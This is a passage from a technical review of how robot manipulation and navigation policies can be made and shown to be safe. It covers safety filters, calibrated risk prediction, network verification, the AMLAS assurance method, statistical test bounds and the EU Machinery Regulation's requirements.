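The filter's calculation then takes 0.36 milliseconds, about 2 percent of each control cycle.

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO by adding everyday objects as obstacles to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Some obstacles stood next to the target and others directly in the arm's path. There were 32 scenarios with 50 attempts each. With the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ on its own, 17.1 percent of attempts were free of collisions. With AEGIS, the figure was 68.9 percent, and the success rate rose from 57.8 to 67.5 percent. The robot probably succeeded more often because it no longer knocked over obstacles that then hid or blocked the target. On the longest tasks, however, the success rate fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent.

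A collision did not end an attempt, so some successful attempts may have included one. The two averages imply that at least 36 percent of attempts with AEGIS succeeded without a collision, compared with at most 17.1 percent for the VLA on its own.

The robot still hit something in nearly a third of attempts. The paper proves that the gripper cannot collide if the vision-language model names the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to failures of these assumptions, such as a misidentified object or an ellipsoid that was too small because the software had discarded points. The proof also covers only the gripper, so the arm's elbow can still hit things.

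None of the obstacles in SafeLIBERO was a person, and Hu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles to future work. They tried AEGIS on a real arm in two tasks and report that it avoided obstacles the unfiltered policy hit, but they give no counts.

SafeVLA and AEGIS have not been evaluated on the same test, so their results do not show which is safer. They also cover different hazards. AEGIS's barrier function needs a safety margin that software can calculate from the scene, which is easy for a milk carton in the robot's way but hard for a knife that may slide off a table when the robot bumps it. SafeVLA can learn to avoid knocking the knife off, since the simulator only has to register that it fell. But SafeVLA has no mechanism to stop an unsafe movement when the robot meets something its training did not prepare it for.

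### Finishing the task after a correction

A filter's correction can move the arm to positions that appear in none of the training demonstrations. Hu and colleagues noticed that after avoiding an obstacle, the arm was sometimes unusually high above the table, where the VLA behaved erratically and did not recover.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this on a real arm with a filter built the same way as AEGIS. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. Each figure below is the share of 20 attempts in which $\pi_{0.5}$ finished the task without a collision.

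| Demonstrations and filter | Sponge | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary demonstrations, with filter | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths without obstacles, with filter | 65% | 75% |
| Several ways around an obstacle, with filter | 75% | 90% |

Adding the filter reduced collisions from every attempt to none, but the arm then hardly ever finished the task. The remedy was to vary the demonstrations without changing their total number. The demonstrators approached the target along curved paths or from the left and right, or showed several ways around an obstacle. The demonstrations then included many of the positions into which the filter might push the arm.

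Huang and colleagues support this with a short proof. It shows that adding the new demonstrations brings the training data as a whole closer to the states the filtered robot will visit, provided the new demonstrations resemble those states more closely than the ordinary ones do. This condition is plausible for avoiding obstacles, but nobody can check it beforehand because the filtered robot's states depend on the policy that training has yet to produce.

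The same experiments compare training and filtering more directly than SafeVLA and AEGIS do. Huang and colleagues took the two policies with better demonstrations and switched the filter off. On the sponge task, the share of attempts without a collision fell from 100 percent to 80 percent for the policy trained on varied paths, and to 65 percent for the one trained on ways around an obstacle. With unfamiliar obstacles, the shares were 50 and 35 percent. Good demonstrations therefore made the filtered robot useful but did not replace the filter. (These policies learned by imitation. A policy that had trained under a cost limit might do better without a filter.)

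With the filter on and familiar obstacles, there were no collisions in 240 attempts across both tasks and two VLAs. The collision rate is therefore below about 1.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, far lower than AEGIS's rate in SafeLIBERO. However, the scenes were simpler, with a single obstacle and two tasks that the team had set up itself.

*SafeLoop* (2026) describes another way to recover, in which a wrapper around an unchanged VLA rolls the arm back when the risk gets too high. In simulation with the VLA OpenVLA-OFT, this reduced the rate of hazards involving the robot's body from 22.9 to 5.7 percent, while the success rate stayed at about 68 percent. Rolling back returns the arm to positions familiar to the VLA, but it does not undo effects on the surroundings, such as a spill.

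### Predicting the risk of each movement

Barrier functions react to the present margin. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that tries to predict what a movement would lead to. A VLA and other planners propose up to 16 movements. For each one, a learned model predicts the state of the scene up to two seconds ahead and estimates the probability of progress, of a collision and of getting stuck. The system ranks the movements by these estimates.

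A separate set of eight fixed checks, written as ordinary code, determines which of the movements the robot may carry out. They include checks for joint limits, forbidden areas, obstacles in the space the robot would sweep through, and whether it could still brake safely at the end of the movement. The learned ranking can only choose among the movements that pass. If none passes, the robot tries to stop safely, then to back up to an earlier state, then to plan again, and finally asks a person for help. The fixed checks have top priority, as the cliff rule did in the robot vacuum.

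The team put much of its effort into calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among all the movements to which it gives a 70 percent chance of collision, about 70 percent really do end in one. The usual measure sorts the predictions into groups and averages the gap:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{observed rate}_b-\text{predicted rate}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. Adding a calibration term to the training reduced this error from 0.14 to 0.04, while the model's ability to distinguish risky movements from safe ones barely changed. If a company sets its threshold at a predicted collision risk of 5 percent and the predictions are 14 percentage points too low, the robot may carry out movements with a real risk of 19 percent.

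The team tested the parts separately in simulation, with 600 attempts for each version.

| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks or ranking | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Fixed checks only | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Both | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The fixed checks prevented most collisions, but the robot got stuck more often. The ranking then made the robot more useful by picking a better movement from those the checks allowed. The final drop from 4 to 3 percent is too small to distinguish from chance with 600 attempts.

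Zhong and colleagues, who work for a Chinese robotics company, report that their model missed 14 percent of collisions in new examples, although its threshold was meant to limit misses to 10 percent. The model's calibration also holds only in conditions like those in which the team measured it, so a new building can invalidate it. Speed is another reason to leave safety to the fixed checks. They take 14 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, whereas a full decision with predictions typically takes 590 milliseconds, long enough for a person to walk almost a metre.

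### Filters that take constraints in words

AEGIS enforces only one kind of constraint, that the robot must not hit the obstacle. A household might want to set its own, such as "avoid the wine bottle". Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that takes such a constraint as text. A learned network uses $\pi_{0.5}$'s internal representation of the camera images, the text and the arm's position to estimate the worst safety margin the robot would reach after a proposed action, under the current constraint. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples other actions and, from those that pass, picks the one closest to the original proposal.

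In simulation, a simple controller carried a block to its goal every time but hit a forbidden object in 76 percent of attempts. The filter reduced these collisions to 46 percent of attempts, but it also reduced the success rate from 100 to 40 percent. In a table-wiping task, collisions fell from 84 to 72 percent, while the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62 to 6 percent. The filter did better at enforcing an order. When the arm had three blocks to stack and the constraint specified which came next, it grasped only correct blocks in 80 percent of attempts and completed the stack in 52 percent, whereas neither happened in any attempt without the filter.

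The words in the constraint did affect the filter. When the controller steered the arm towards an object in the block-carrying task, the arm touched that object 26 percent of the time if the constraint named it and 74 percent if it did not. With objects that had not appeared in the filter's training, the arm touched the named object in 52 percent of attempts. So the filter can partly link words to objects, but that collision rate is far too high for a wine bottle, let alone a child. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter offers no guarantees.

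During training, the simulator defined failure by the distance to the named object. Spills and similar failures have no simple measure, so the team tested how well vision-language models could tell from a picture whether the robot had broken a constraint. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 did best of the eleven models, correctly classifying 95.2 percent of the harmless pictures but only 56.4 percent of those showing failures. Several others called almost every picture harmless. Such a model would score about 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of harmless and failure pictures, but as a safety filter it would miss almost every failure.

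### Proving a property of a small network

Nobody can prove much about a whole VLA, because the methods that check every possible input of a neural network work only for small networks. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, therefore divide the policy in two. A large model condenses the images and the instruction into a short list of numbers between $-1$ and 1. A small network uses this list and readings from simple safety sensors to choose the action. In an indoor driving test, the sensor readings were eleven distances from a laser scanner, and the small network had two layers of 32 units, or about 2,000 parameters. VLAs commonly have billions.

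The properties to prove have the form

$$s\in\mathcal R\ \Rightarrow\ \pi_S(s,z)\notin\mathcal Y_{\text{unsafe}}\quad\text{for every }z$$

where $s$ is the sensor reading, $\mathcal R$ is a set of dangerous readings, $z$ is the list from the large model and $\pi_S$ is the small network. For example, if the laser measures less than 40 centimetres straight ahead, the network must never choose to drive forward. The words "for every $z$" carry most of the weight. The large model may misread the instruction or see things that are not there, and the property still holds, because the proof covers every list of numbers it could possibly send.

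Training does not make the small network safe for every input, so a verification program searches the inputs before the robot goes into use and marks the regions where it can certify the property. In those regions, the robot carries out the network's actions directly, while elsewhere a runtime check tests each action and replaces any that are unsafe. Corsi and colleagues report no safety violations and only small losses in performance in three simulated settings, and the indoor policy also ran on a real robot without further training.

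The certificate is slightly weaker than the word "proof" suggests, because the verification program relies on random sampling. With a stated confidence, at most a share $\rho$ of the certified region is in fact unsafe. The resulting bound on the rate of violations is

$$\beta\le\rho\,\bar d\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the share of all inputs that the program certified and $\bar d$ measures how strongly the robot's time is concentrated on a few of them. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1 percent and $\mu$ is 95 percent. If the robot met all inputs equally often, $\bar d$ would be 1 and the bound just under 0.1 percent. A real robot may work only in similar-looking corridors. If it spends all its time there and they make up 1 percent of the possible inputs, $\bar d$ is at least 100 and the bound rises to at least 9.5 percent. The true rate may be far lower, as the tests suggest, but the certificate alone does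 not establish that.

The property also refers to sensor readings, not to the room itself. A laser can pass through a glass door or under a tabletop, so the network may steer the robot into either without breaking the rule. Collision avoidance and staying inside a marked area fit this form well because they can be expressed with a few distances or a position. Semantic hazards, which depend on what an object is, fit poorly because distances alone do not identify the object.

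## The York method: from a hazard to a requirement that can be tested

Safety filters and proofs enforce a limit that someone has already chosen. Choosing that limit is harder when a learned component has to recognise the danger, because an inspector cannot check an instruction as loose as "detect people". Researchers at the University of York have developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for turning a hazard into a numerical requirement on a learned component and collecting evidence that the component meets it.

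Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Describe the system and its surroundings, and give the learned component its share of the system's safety requirements.
2. Translate that share into performance and robustness requirements that a developer can measure.
3. Specify and collect the data.
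4. Train the model and test it on data kept out of training.
5. Have an independent team verify it on data the developers have never seen.
6. Install it, test it again and monitor it in use.

Each stage adds a part to a written safety argument, and if a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one. The method is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples, such as object detectors. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the method for a car that must recognise stop signs. The same steps suit a mobile robot that must stop for people.

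### From a collision to a missed detection

Suppose a robot carries boxes through a warehouse at up to 1.2 metres per second and could run into someone, and the company accepts at most one such collision in 100,000 hours of operation. AMLAS takes this figure as given. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving it from an existing system, a standard, or the views of experts and users.

The robot has two ways of detecting people. A laser scanner 20 centimetres above the floor triggers a stop when anything ahead crosses its beam. A camera with a learned detector covers people the scanner misses, such as someone stepping down from a ladder. Suppose a person is in the robot's way 20 times an hour, and the scanner misses them in one encounter out of 10,000. The camera may then miss this share of the remaining encounters:

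$$\frac{10^{-5}}{20\times10^{-4}}=0.005$$

With the scanner as a backup, the camera is allowed to miss one person in 200. Without the scanner, it would be allowed to miss only one in two million, which is why Hawkins and colleagues want designers to count conventional backups when they divide up a requirement. But the one-in-200 limit applies to the hard encounters, and a detector that almost never misses a standing person may do much worse with someone halfway down a ladder.

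The number of encounters depends on how people behave. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) models this for a farm robot whose light can injure people nearby. In the model, people aware of the risk have a 30 percent chance of entering the most dangerous zone, less aware people 50 percent, and people determined to reach the robot 100 percent. Training the warehouse staff could likewise reduce encounters without changing the detector.

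The camera also has to detect people early enough. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and 0.8 to brake, and the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the separation formula for collaborative arms gives a minimum distance of 2.6 metres. Adding 0.4 metres for measurement errors makes it 3 metres.

### One sentence with a number

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, offer a template for such a requirement. It has places for the context, the condition, the quantity to measure, its threshold, the number of inputs, the probability of failure and the confidence. Adapted to the warehouse robot, it gives:

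> The detector shall report any adult before they come within 3 metres of the robot, if they are in its path, outside the scanner's beam and at least half visible. It shall do so in at least 99.5 percent of encounters, with 95 percent confidence. The requirement applies in the mapped aisles of this warehouse, in light of 100 to 1,000 lux, with the robot driving at up to 1.2 metres per second.

The sentence does not cover visiting children, other buildings, or anyone who steps out from behind a shelf 2 metres ahead, so the company has to deal with each separately. At blind corners, for example, it could limit the robot to 0.7 metres per second, a speed at which the robot can stop within those 2 metres with the same allowance for errors.

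The 99.5 percent figure is a performance requirement. A robustness requirement adds that the detector must reach this figure throughout the stated range of light, posture and visibility. Otherwise, good results with standing people could hide poor results with crouching ones.

The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. In one example, Hawkins and colleagues require a detector to identify people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. If that accuracy includes empty images, and people appear in only 5 percent of images, a detector that never reports anyone would pass with a score of 0.95. The warehouse requirement avoids this by counting only encounters with people.

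For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues first set three requirements. The detector must find a sign in 95 percent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They then combine all three into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. This seems inconsistent with their remark that a single threshold is rarely enough for safety. Like SafeVLA's total cost, a combined score can hide an increase in the more dangerous errors, so an inspector would learn more from the three separate numbers.

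False alarms need a limit too. At ten images a second, a 1 percent false alarm rate means one false alarm every ten seconds on average. The car can tolerate this because its software combines many frames before it acts. A robot that stopped at every false alarm would hardly move, and the staff would be tempted to switch the detector off.

### Training data and hidden test data

AMLAS sets requirements for the data because the examples largely determine what a detector learns. Four properties matter:

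- *Relevance:* the images should resemble those from the robot's own camera, at its height. In the stop-sign example, the pictures come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not exist on British roads.
- *Completeness:* the data should cover the combinations of conditions. Four light levels, six postures, three degrees of concealment and five kinds of clothing already make 360.
- *Accuracy:* the labels should be correct.
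- *Balance:* no important group should be too rare. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came from a group of patients that was 93.6 percent male.

Labels can be accurate only if people agree on what they are labelling. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in their survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, note that nobody can fully specify a concept such as "pedestrian". They cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 percent of the time. One remedy in the survey is to write a partial specification, which covers what people can define, such as how a body's parts connect, and let the model learn the rest from data.

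The verification team collects its own data and hides it from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass on those images without fixing the general weakness. The team looks for difficult but realistic cases. In the stop-sign example, it adds artificial fog until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then compares that level with the fog expected on the road. A warehouse team could dim the lights in the same way. If the lights in the aisles never fall below 100 lux and the detector first fails at 60 lux, the detector has some margin.

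The tests have to run again on the robot's own computer. A smaller computer may need to store the model's parameters with fewer digits, which can make the detector worse.

### The written argument

The resulting document is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. AMLAS provides diagrams in which a claim at the top branches into smaller claims until each rests on evidence, such as a test report. Contexts and assumptions appear beside the claims that depend on them.

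This lets an inspector challenge one step without reading the model. For example, the company may have counted its 20 encounters an hour during the day shift. If the night shift has 60, the camera must miss no more than one person in 600, instead of one in 200, and the original tests are no longer sufficient.

The argument assumes that the company found the right hazards. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also concede that AMLAS, which Hawkins helped to create, gives no detailed method for writing the requirements or tracing them from one level to the next. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for its limited software support and its incomplete treatment of systems that keep learning in use. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) finds a similar gap in the wider literature on testing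 machine learning, which offers no machine-checkable chain from requirement to measure to test result.

### Tracing a number back to its hazard

Shahbeigi and colleagues try to supply the missing steps for a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane. The car must leave its safe area less than once in 100 million hours. From this they derive that the error in its estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 camera frames in a row. The final requirements are that the lane detector has an accuracy of at least 0.889 and that more than 99.5 percent of the lane markings it reports are real.

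The weakest step is the treatment of consecutive errors. An accuracy of 0.889 means that 11.1 percent of frames are wrong. If the errors were independent, the probability of 143 in a row would be about $10^{-136}$. But if a worn marking causes the first error, it may well cause the other 142. Using a model in which errors tend to persist, Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate a required accuracy of 0.973. They then settle on 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors, citing other safeguards and test results. They do not show how much each safeguard contributes, so a reader cannot trace the number past their judgement to the hazard.

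They also state that errors that recur under the same conditions need fixing during development, because no probability can make them acceptable. The warehouse requirement counts encounters instead of images for a related reason. If someone in dark overalls stands in front of a dark shelf, the camera may miss them in every image it takes.

To keep the work manageable, Shahbeigi and colleagues begin with a small set of operating conditions, such as sunshine, and add others, such as rain, one at a time. The warehouse could approve the robot for the day shift first and then repeat the tests at night.

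### Extending the method to reinforcement learning

A policy that learns by trial and error has no fixed set of labelled examples. Its safety also depends on sequences of actions, so checking each action separately is not enough. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the three data sets with plans for training, testing and verification. If the policy trains in a simulator, the four data properties apply to the simulator.

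They tried this on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The developers tested the policy from random starting positions, and the verification plan added runs that began close to the obstacle.

| Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 runs) | Random verification (500 runs) | Starts near the obstacle (250 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
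| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of runs | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of runs | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed the random tests but failed to meet two of the three requirements in the targeted tests. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should go back and revise its plans, which is how the method should work.

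Even the passes are weak evidence that the policy meets its requirements. The unsafe-zone requirement limits the time in the zone on every run, but the tests compare that limit with an average, and an average of 15.5 steps could include many runs of 30. A success rate of 60.8 percent in 500 runs could easily come from a policy whose true rate is 58 percent.

### Requirements over time

A rule such as "stop soon after a person comes near" concerns a whole sequence of measurements. Signal temporal logic is a notation for such rules. It uses $G$ for "at every moment in this period" and $F$ for "at some moment in this period". For the warehouse robot, one rule might be

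$$G_{[0,1]}\bigl(d<3\ \rightarrow\ F_{[0,1.5]}(v\le0.1)\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the person in metres and $v$ is the robot's speed in metres per second. If the person is nearer than 3 metres at any moment in the first second, the robot must slow to 0.1 metres per second or less within 1.5 seconds of that moment.

Software can also calculate a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. For this rule, the score is

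$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le1}\ \max\Bigl\{d(t)-3,\ \max_{t\le s\le t+1.5}\bigl(0.1-v(s)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

The outer minimum picks the worst moment. At each moment, the robot can satisfy the rule either because the person is far enough away or because it slows down in time. Suppose the robot drives towards someone who is standing still, and brakes rather late:

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Score from this moment |
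|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
| 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.90 | |
| 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.15 | |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 0 | |

At 0.5 seconds the person is already too near, and the lowest speed in the next 1.5 seconds is 0.15. The robot is therefore 0.05 metres per second too fast, and the whole run scores −0.05. Braking a tenth of a second earlier would have raised the score to 0.10. (The formula compares metres with metres per second, so the size of the score depends on the units, though its sign does not.)

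### SAFE-SMART

*SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores to divide the work between a regulator and a robot's designers. The regulator writes the rules as formulas and applies them to recorded runs, without needing access to the policy's parameters. The designers then adjust the rewards and retrain the policy.

The team tried this on a policy that drives in the video game Mario Kart and on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Each policy completed 100 runs before and after retraining.

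| Rule | Runs that satisfied it, before and after | Worst score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Kart stays below the speed limit | 30%, 83% | −12, −10 |
| Kart returns to the track within 60 time steps | 8%, 99% | −19, −19 |
| Robot avoids long, sharp turns | 9%, 36% | −0.03, −0.03 |
| Robot reaches its goal within 800 time steps | 18%, 54% | −1.65, −0.88 |
| Robot moves away from an obstacle within 50 time steps | 45%, 67% | −0.23, −0.23 |

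Retraining made violations of all five rules less frequent, but for three of the rules the worst violation was as bad as before. The robot still lingered near obstacles in a third of its runs, and none of the obstacles was a person.

Sanano and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit rules that the policy rarely or never breaks in the recorded runs. Serious injuries are usually that rare, so the number of runs matters.

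### Three million hours

Suppose a robot fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers look for the value of $p$ at which such a lucky series would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the upper bound on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence, as 13.9 percent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 percent after 50. The warehouse detector is allowed to miss at most 0.5 percent of people, and showing that it meets this limit with the same confidence takes about 600 encounters without a miss. If it misses one person, the total rises to about 950 encounters, according to the exact formula that *CORE-RL* (2026) uses for learned policies.

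Test trials can easily fail to be independent. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, however often the robot handles each one. Similarly, if six volunteers each step off a ladder 100 times, the company has 600 encounters but only six people. If the detector fails on particular builds or clothes, a test with no failures on those six people is still compatible with it missing 39 percent of the workforce.

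By the same reasoning, a tester who wants to establish an hourly failure rate needs failure-free operation for three times the target interval between failures. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours takes about 3 million hours, or 342 years for a single robot. A thousand robots working around the clock could do it in 125 days, if they work in representative conditions and no update changes their behaviour during that time.

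A robot with a high reliability percentage can still fail often if it is busy. At 99 percent reliability, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day fails 100 times a day. Testers can establish 99 percent reliability with 300 flawless movements, but they would need about 11 million, or three years of the robot's work, to establish that it fails at most once a year.

### Performance level d

Makers of safety functions routinely state rates below one dangerous failure per million hours. They use performance levels from a to e. Level d covers rates from one dangerous failure per 10 million hours up to one per million hours, according to the component maker IDEC. This level is common for robots. For example, Hyundai Robotics' *Safety performance* lists level d for a collaborative arm.

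Engineers calculate each function's failure rate from the failure data of its parts, the structure of the circuit and the share of faults its self-tests detect, so they do not have to run it for 3 million hours. Universal Robots' *A Tool for the Easy Application of the Control Standard* (2021) offers customers such values for 15 certified safety functions. A learned policy has no comparable parts whose failure rates engineers could combine. Aviation has the same difficulty. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) notes that engineers have verified numerical safety targets only for hardware, and that current guidance does not explain how to turn those targets into requirements for a learned component.

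As with the tea-carrying arm, such a rate covers only failures of the safety function, not unsafe movements produced by the policy. Suppose 1 percent of an arm's 10,000 daily movements are unsafe, and a level d function stops the arm whenever it violates a speed or distance limit. That function fails less than once in 114 years. But if one unsafe movement in 1,000 is of a kind the function does not monitor, such as leaving a pan's handle over the edge of a stove, the arm makes such a movement about every ten days even when the function has not failed.

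A learned component inside the safety function makes this distinction less clear. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot that stops when a neural network detects something in its workspace, and slows to 70 percent of normal speed when something is in a strip 0.3 to 0.6 metres wide around the workspace. The network could miss a person even if every part of the circuit works. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second would also cross the strip in less than 0.4 seconds, which leaves the robot little time to slow down. The paper presents the system as a research prototype rather than a certified safety system.

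### No list of conditions covers a home

The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence covering every defined operating scenario. A warehouse manager can define many of these scenarios by fixing the lighting and keeping children out. A robot's maker cannot do this for its customers' homes, where the robot may encounter a mirror, a toddler under a blanket or a visitor asleep on the floor. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes complete specification in advance as unrealistic for learned systems in such open-ended surroundings.

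The objection is valid, and testing in more homes addresses only part of it. Even if a robot works without failure in 50 randomly chosen homes, up to 5.8 percent of all homes may still contain something that makes it fail.

A maker could respond by claiming less, for example by approving a robot only for carrying laundry along a mapped hallway with the light on and no children in the home. The robot would have to recognise when these conditions no longer hold. A light sensor and a map can check some of them, but checking for children depends on another learned detector or on the family. Conditions that a simple sensor can check are therefore much more useful than conditions only written in a manual.

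Simulation can cover more variations than any test house. *Physical AI* reports a comparison of six versions of a policy in which success on real robots correlated closely with success in simulation (0.92) but only weakly with the policy's error on recorded demonstrations (0.31). This makes simulation useful for choosing between policies, but a high correlation does not establish a failure rate. Simulators also handle wet and transparent surfaces badly, and both are common in homes. Simulators may be most useful for finding failures. *ROBOGATE* (2026) searches for the conditions at which a policy's success rate falls to 50 percent, and passes a policy only if it has no collisions. A result of no collisions means little without the number of runs, since 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of 3 percent.

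Makers can also keep checking after the sale. Paterson and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the component still meets its requirements and, separately, whether the requirements are still the right ones. When an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer went into use, its developers discovered hazards that their original analysis had missed. Makers of household robots could use low robustness scores to spot near misses before anyone gets hurt.

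Operating experience can also justify a larger fleet. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for aircraft, which may complete only about 1,000 test flights before certification. The regulator needs enough confidence for the first six months with a few aircraft, and experience from those months then supports flying more aircraft for the next six. The argument also relies on prior confidence based on how engineers developed the software, and that confidence is harder to justify for a learned policy.

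Without that confidence, the fleet has to grow slowly. If 100 household robots run continuously for six months without a serious failure, they accumulate about 438,000 hours. The upper bound on the failure rate is then one failure in 146,000 hours. If the maker expands to 1,000 robots, that bound allows 30 serious failures in the next six months.

The remaining option is to use a policy that people can inspect. Hawkins and colleagues describe choosing the simplest model that meets the safety requirements, and mention decision trees, which people can follow, for problems with few inputs. Camera images have far too many inputs for a decision tree, but the rule for stopping can still be simple. A slow robot could stop for anything in its path that is not on its map, whether or not it is a person. Nobody would then have to define "person", and an inspector could begin testing the rule with a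 cardboard box. However, the robot would also stop for cats, curtains and shopping bags, which would annoy its owners.

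## The EU Machinery Regulation: a legal limit on task and movement space

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who put machines on the EU market will have to meet the essential safety requirements of Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces a 2006 directive. Machines already placed on the market under the directive may stay on sale.

The York method produces a number for one robot in one warehouse. The Regulation's requirements, in its Annex III, have to cover everything from chainsaws to humanoids, so they contain few numbers, and their meaning becomes clear only when someone applies them to a particular machine. Two robots will serve as examples. One is a fixed factory arm with a learned policy that picks castings out of a bin and puts them in a tray, while a laser scanner and a hand-written speed cap protect people nearby. The other is a general-purpose humanoid that takes spoken instructions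 in a hotel. (The European Union leaves out household appliances that its rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover. That probably removes robot vacuums, and it is unclear whether it removes a humanoid sold for the home.)

### Task and movement space

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III covers control systems, and some of its requirements apply only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. The control system of such a machine must not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space". People disagree about whether a policy that has finished training counts as self-evolving. The discussion here assumes for now that it does.

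The movement space is a physical limit. If $M$ is the permitted space and $B(q)$ is the region that the robot and its load fill with the joints at $q$, the control system has to ensure that

$$B(q(t))\subseteq M\quad\text{at every moment }t$$

For the arm, $M$ could be a box around the bin and the tray, much smaller than the space the arm can reach. If the arm has the same top speed, delay and brakes as the tea-carrying arm, it needs 30 centimetres to stop, so a safety filter has to start braking that far from the side of the box. An inspector can test this by commanding the arm toward each side in turn, without knowing anything about the policy.

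The humanoid's $M$ is a floor plan. A robot of average height that topples at the boundary lands about 1.6 metres beyond it. Its maker could argue that the control system did not make the robot fall, but the robot could still hit a guest standing there. Keeping the robot 1.6 metres inside the boundary would prevent this, but would leave no usable floor in a 2-metre strip across the lobby.

The arm's task of moving castings of up to 4 kilograms from this bin to that tray is easy to define, but the policy may still learn new ways to grip them. In the recitals, which give the reasons for the law, the European Union describes machines that work on defined tasks yet can "learn to perform new actions in this context".

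The humanoid's task is much harder to define. If the maker defines it as whatever the staff ask for, the clause excludes nothing. The Regulation gives some grounds for rejecting that definition, because it describes a machine as parts joined "for a specific application", which a recital explains as "well-defined operations". A list of forty permitted jobs would be easy to check, but the hotel would lose the flexibility it paid for.

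A more useful definition would limit the kinds of objects and places. The robot might be allowed to carry objects weighing up to 5 kilograms between mapped surfaces on the second floor, as long as the objects are not hot, sharp or alive. This allows thousands of different instructions. Sensors can check the weight and location, but recognising a sharp object will usually require another learned model.

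Besides putting the definition in the manual, makers have to design for foreseeable misuse, which includes anything that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". If a robot understands speech, guests will predictably ask it to hold a baby, so it has to be able to refuse.

Even then, the humanoid could drape a towel over a hot lamp without leaving its task or its movement space. Section 1.2.1 has a general rule that control systems must prevent hazardous situations, but it includes no test for this kind of hazard.

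### Records and corrections

The control system must also be able to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software that performs safety functions, and this data must be kept for a year. A separate log of interventions and new versions of safety software must be kept for five years. Both records are only for showing a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies, and this clause gives an injured worker no right to see them.

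For the arm, a useful record would contain the measured distance, the permitted speed and any correction. At 170 checks a second and 100 bytes per check, that is about half a terabyte a year. If the arm used a learned detector instead of the scanner, the entry "no person" would be of little use without the picture it was based on. Ten pictures a second of 100 kilobytes each would come to about 32 terabytes a year. The Regulation does not specify which of these a maker has to keep. Its recording requirement also covers only the safety software, so if the humanoid's planner chooses a dangerous place for a tray, there may be no record of why.

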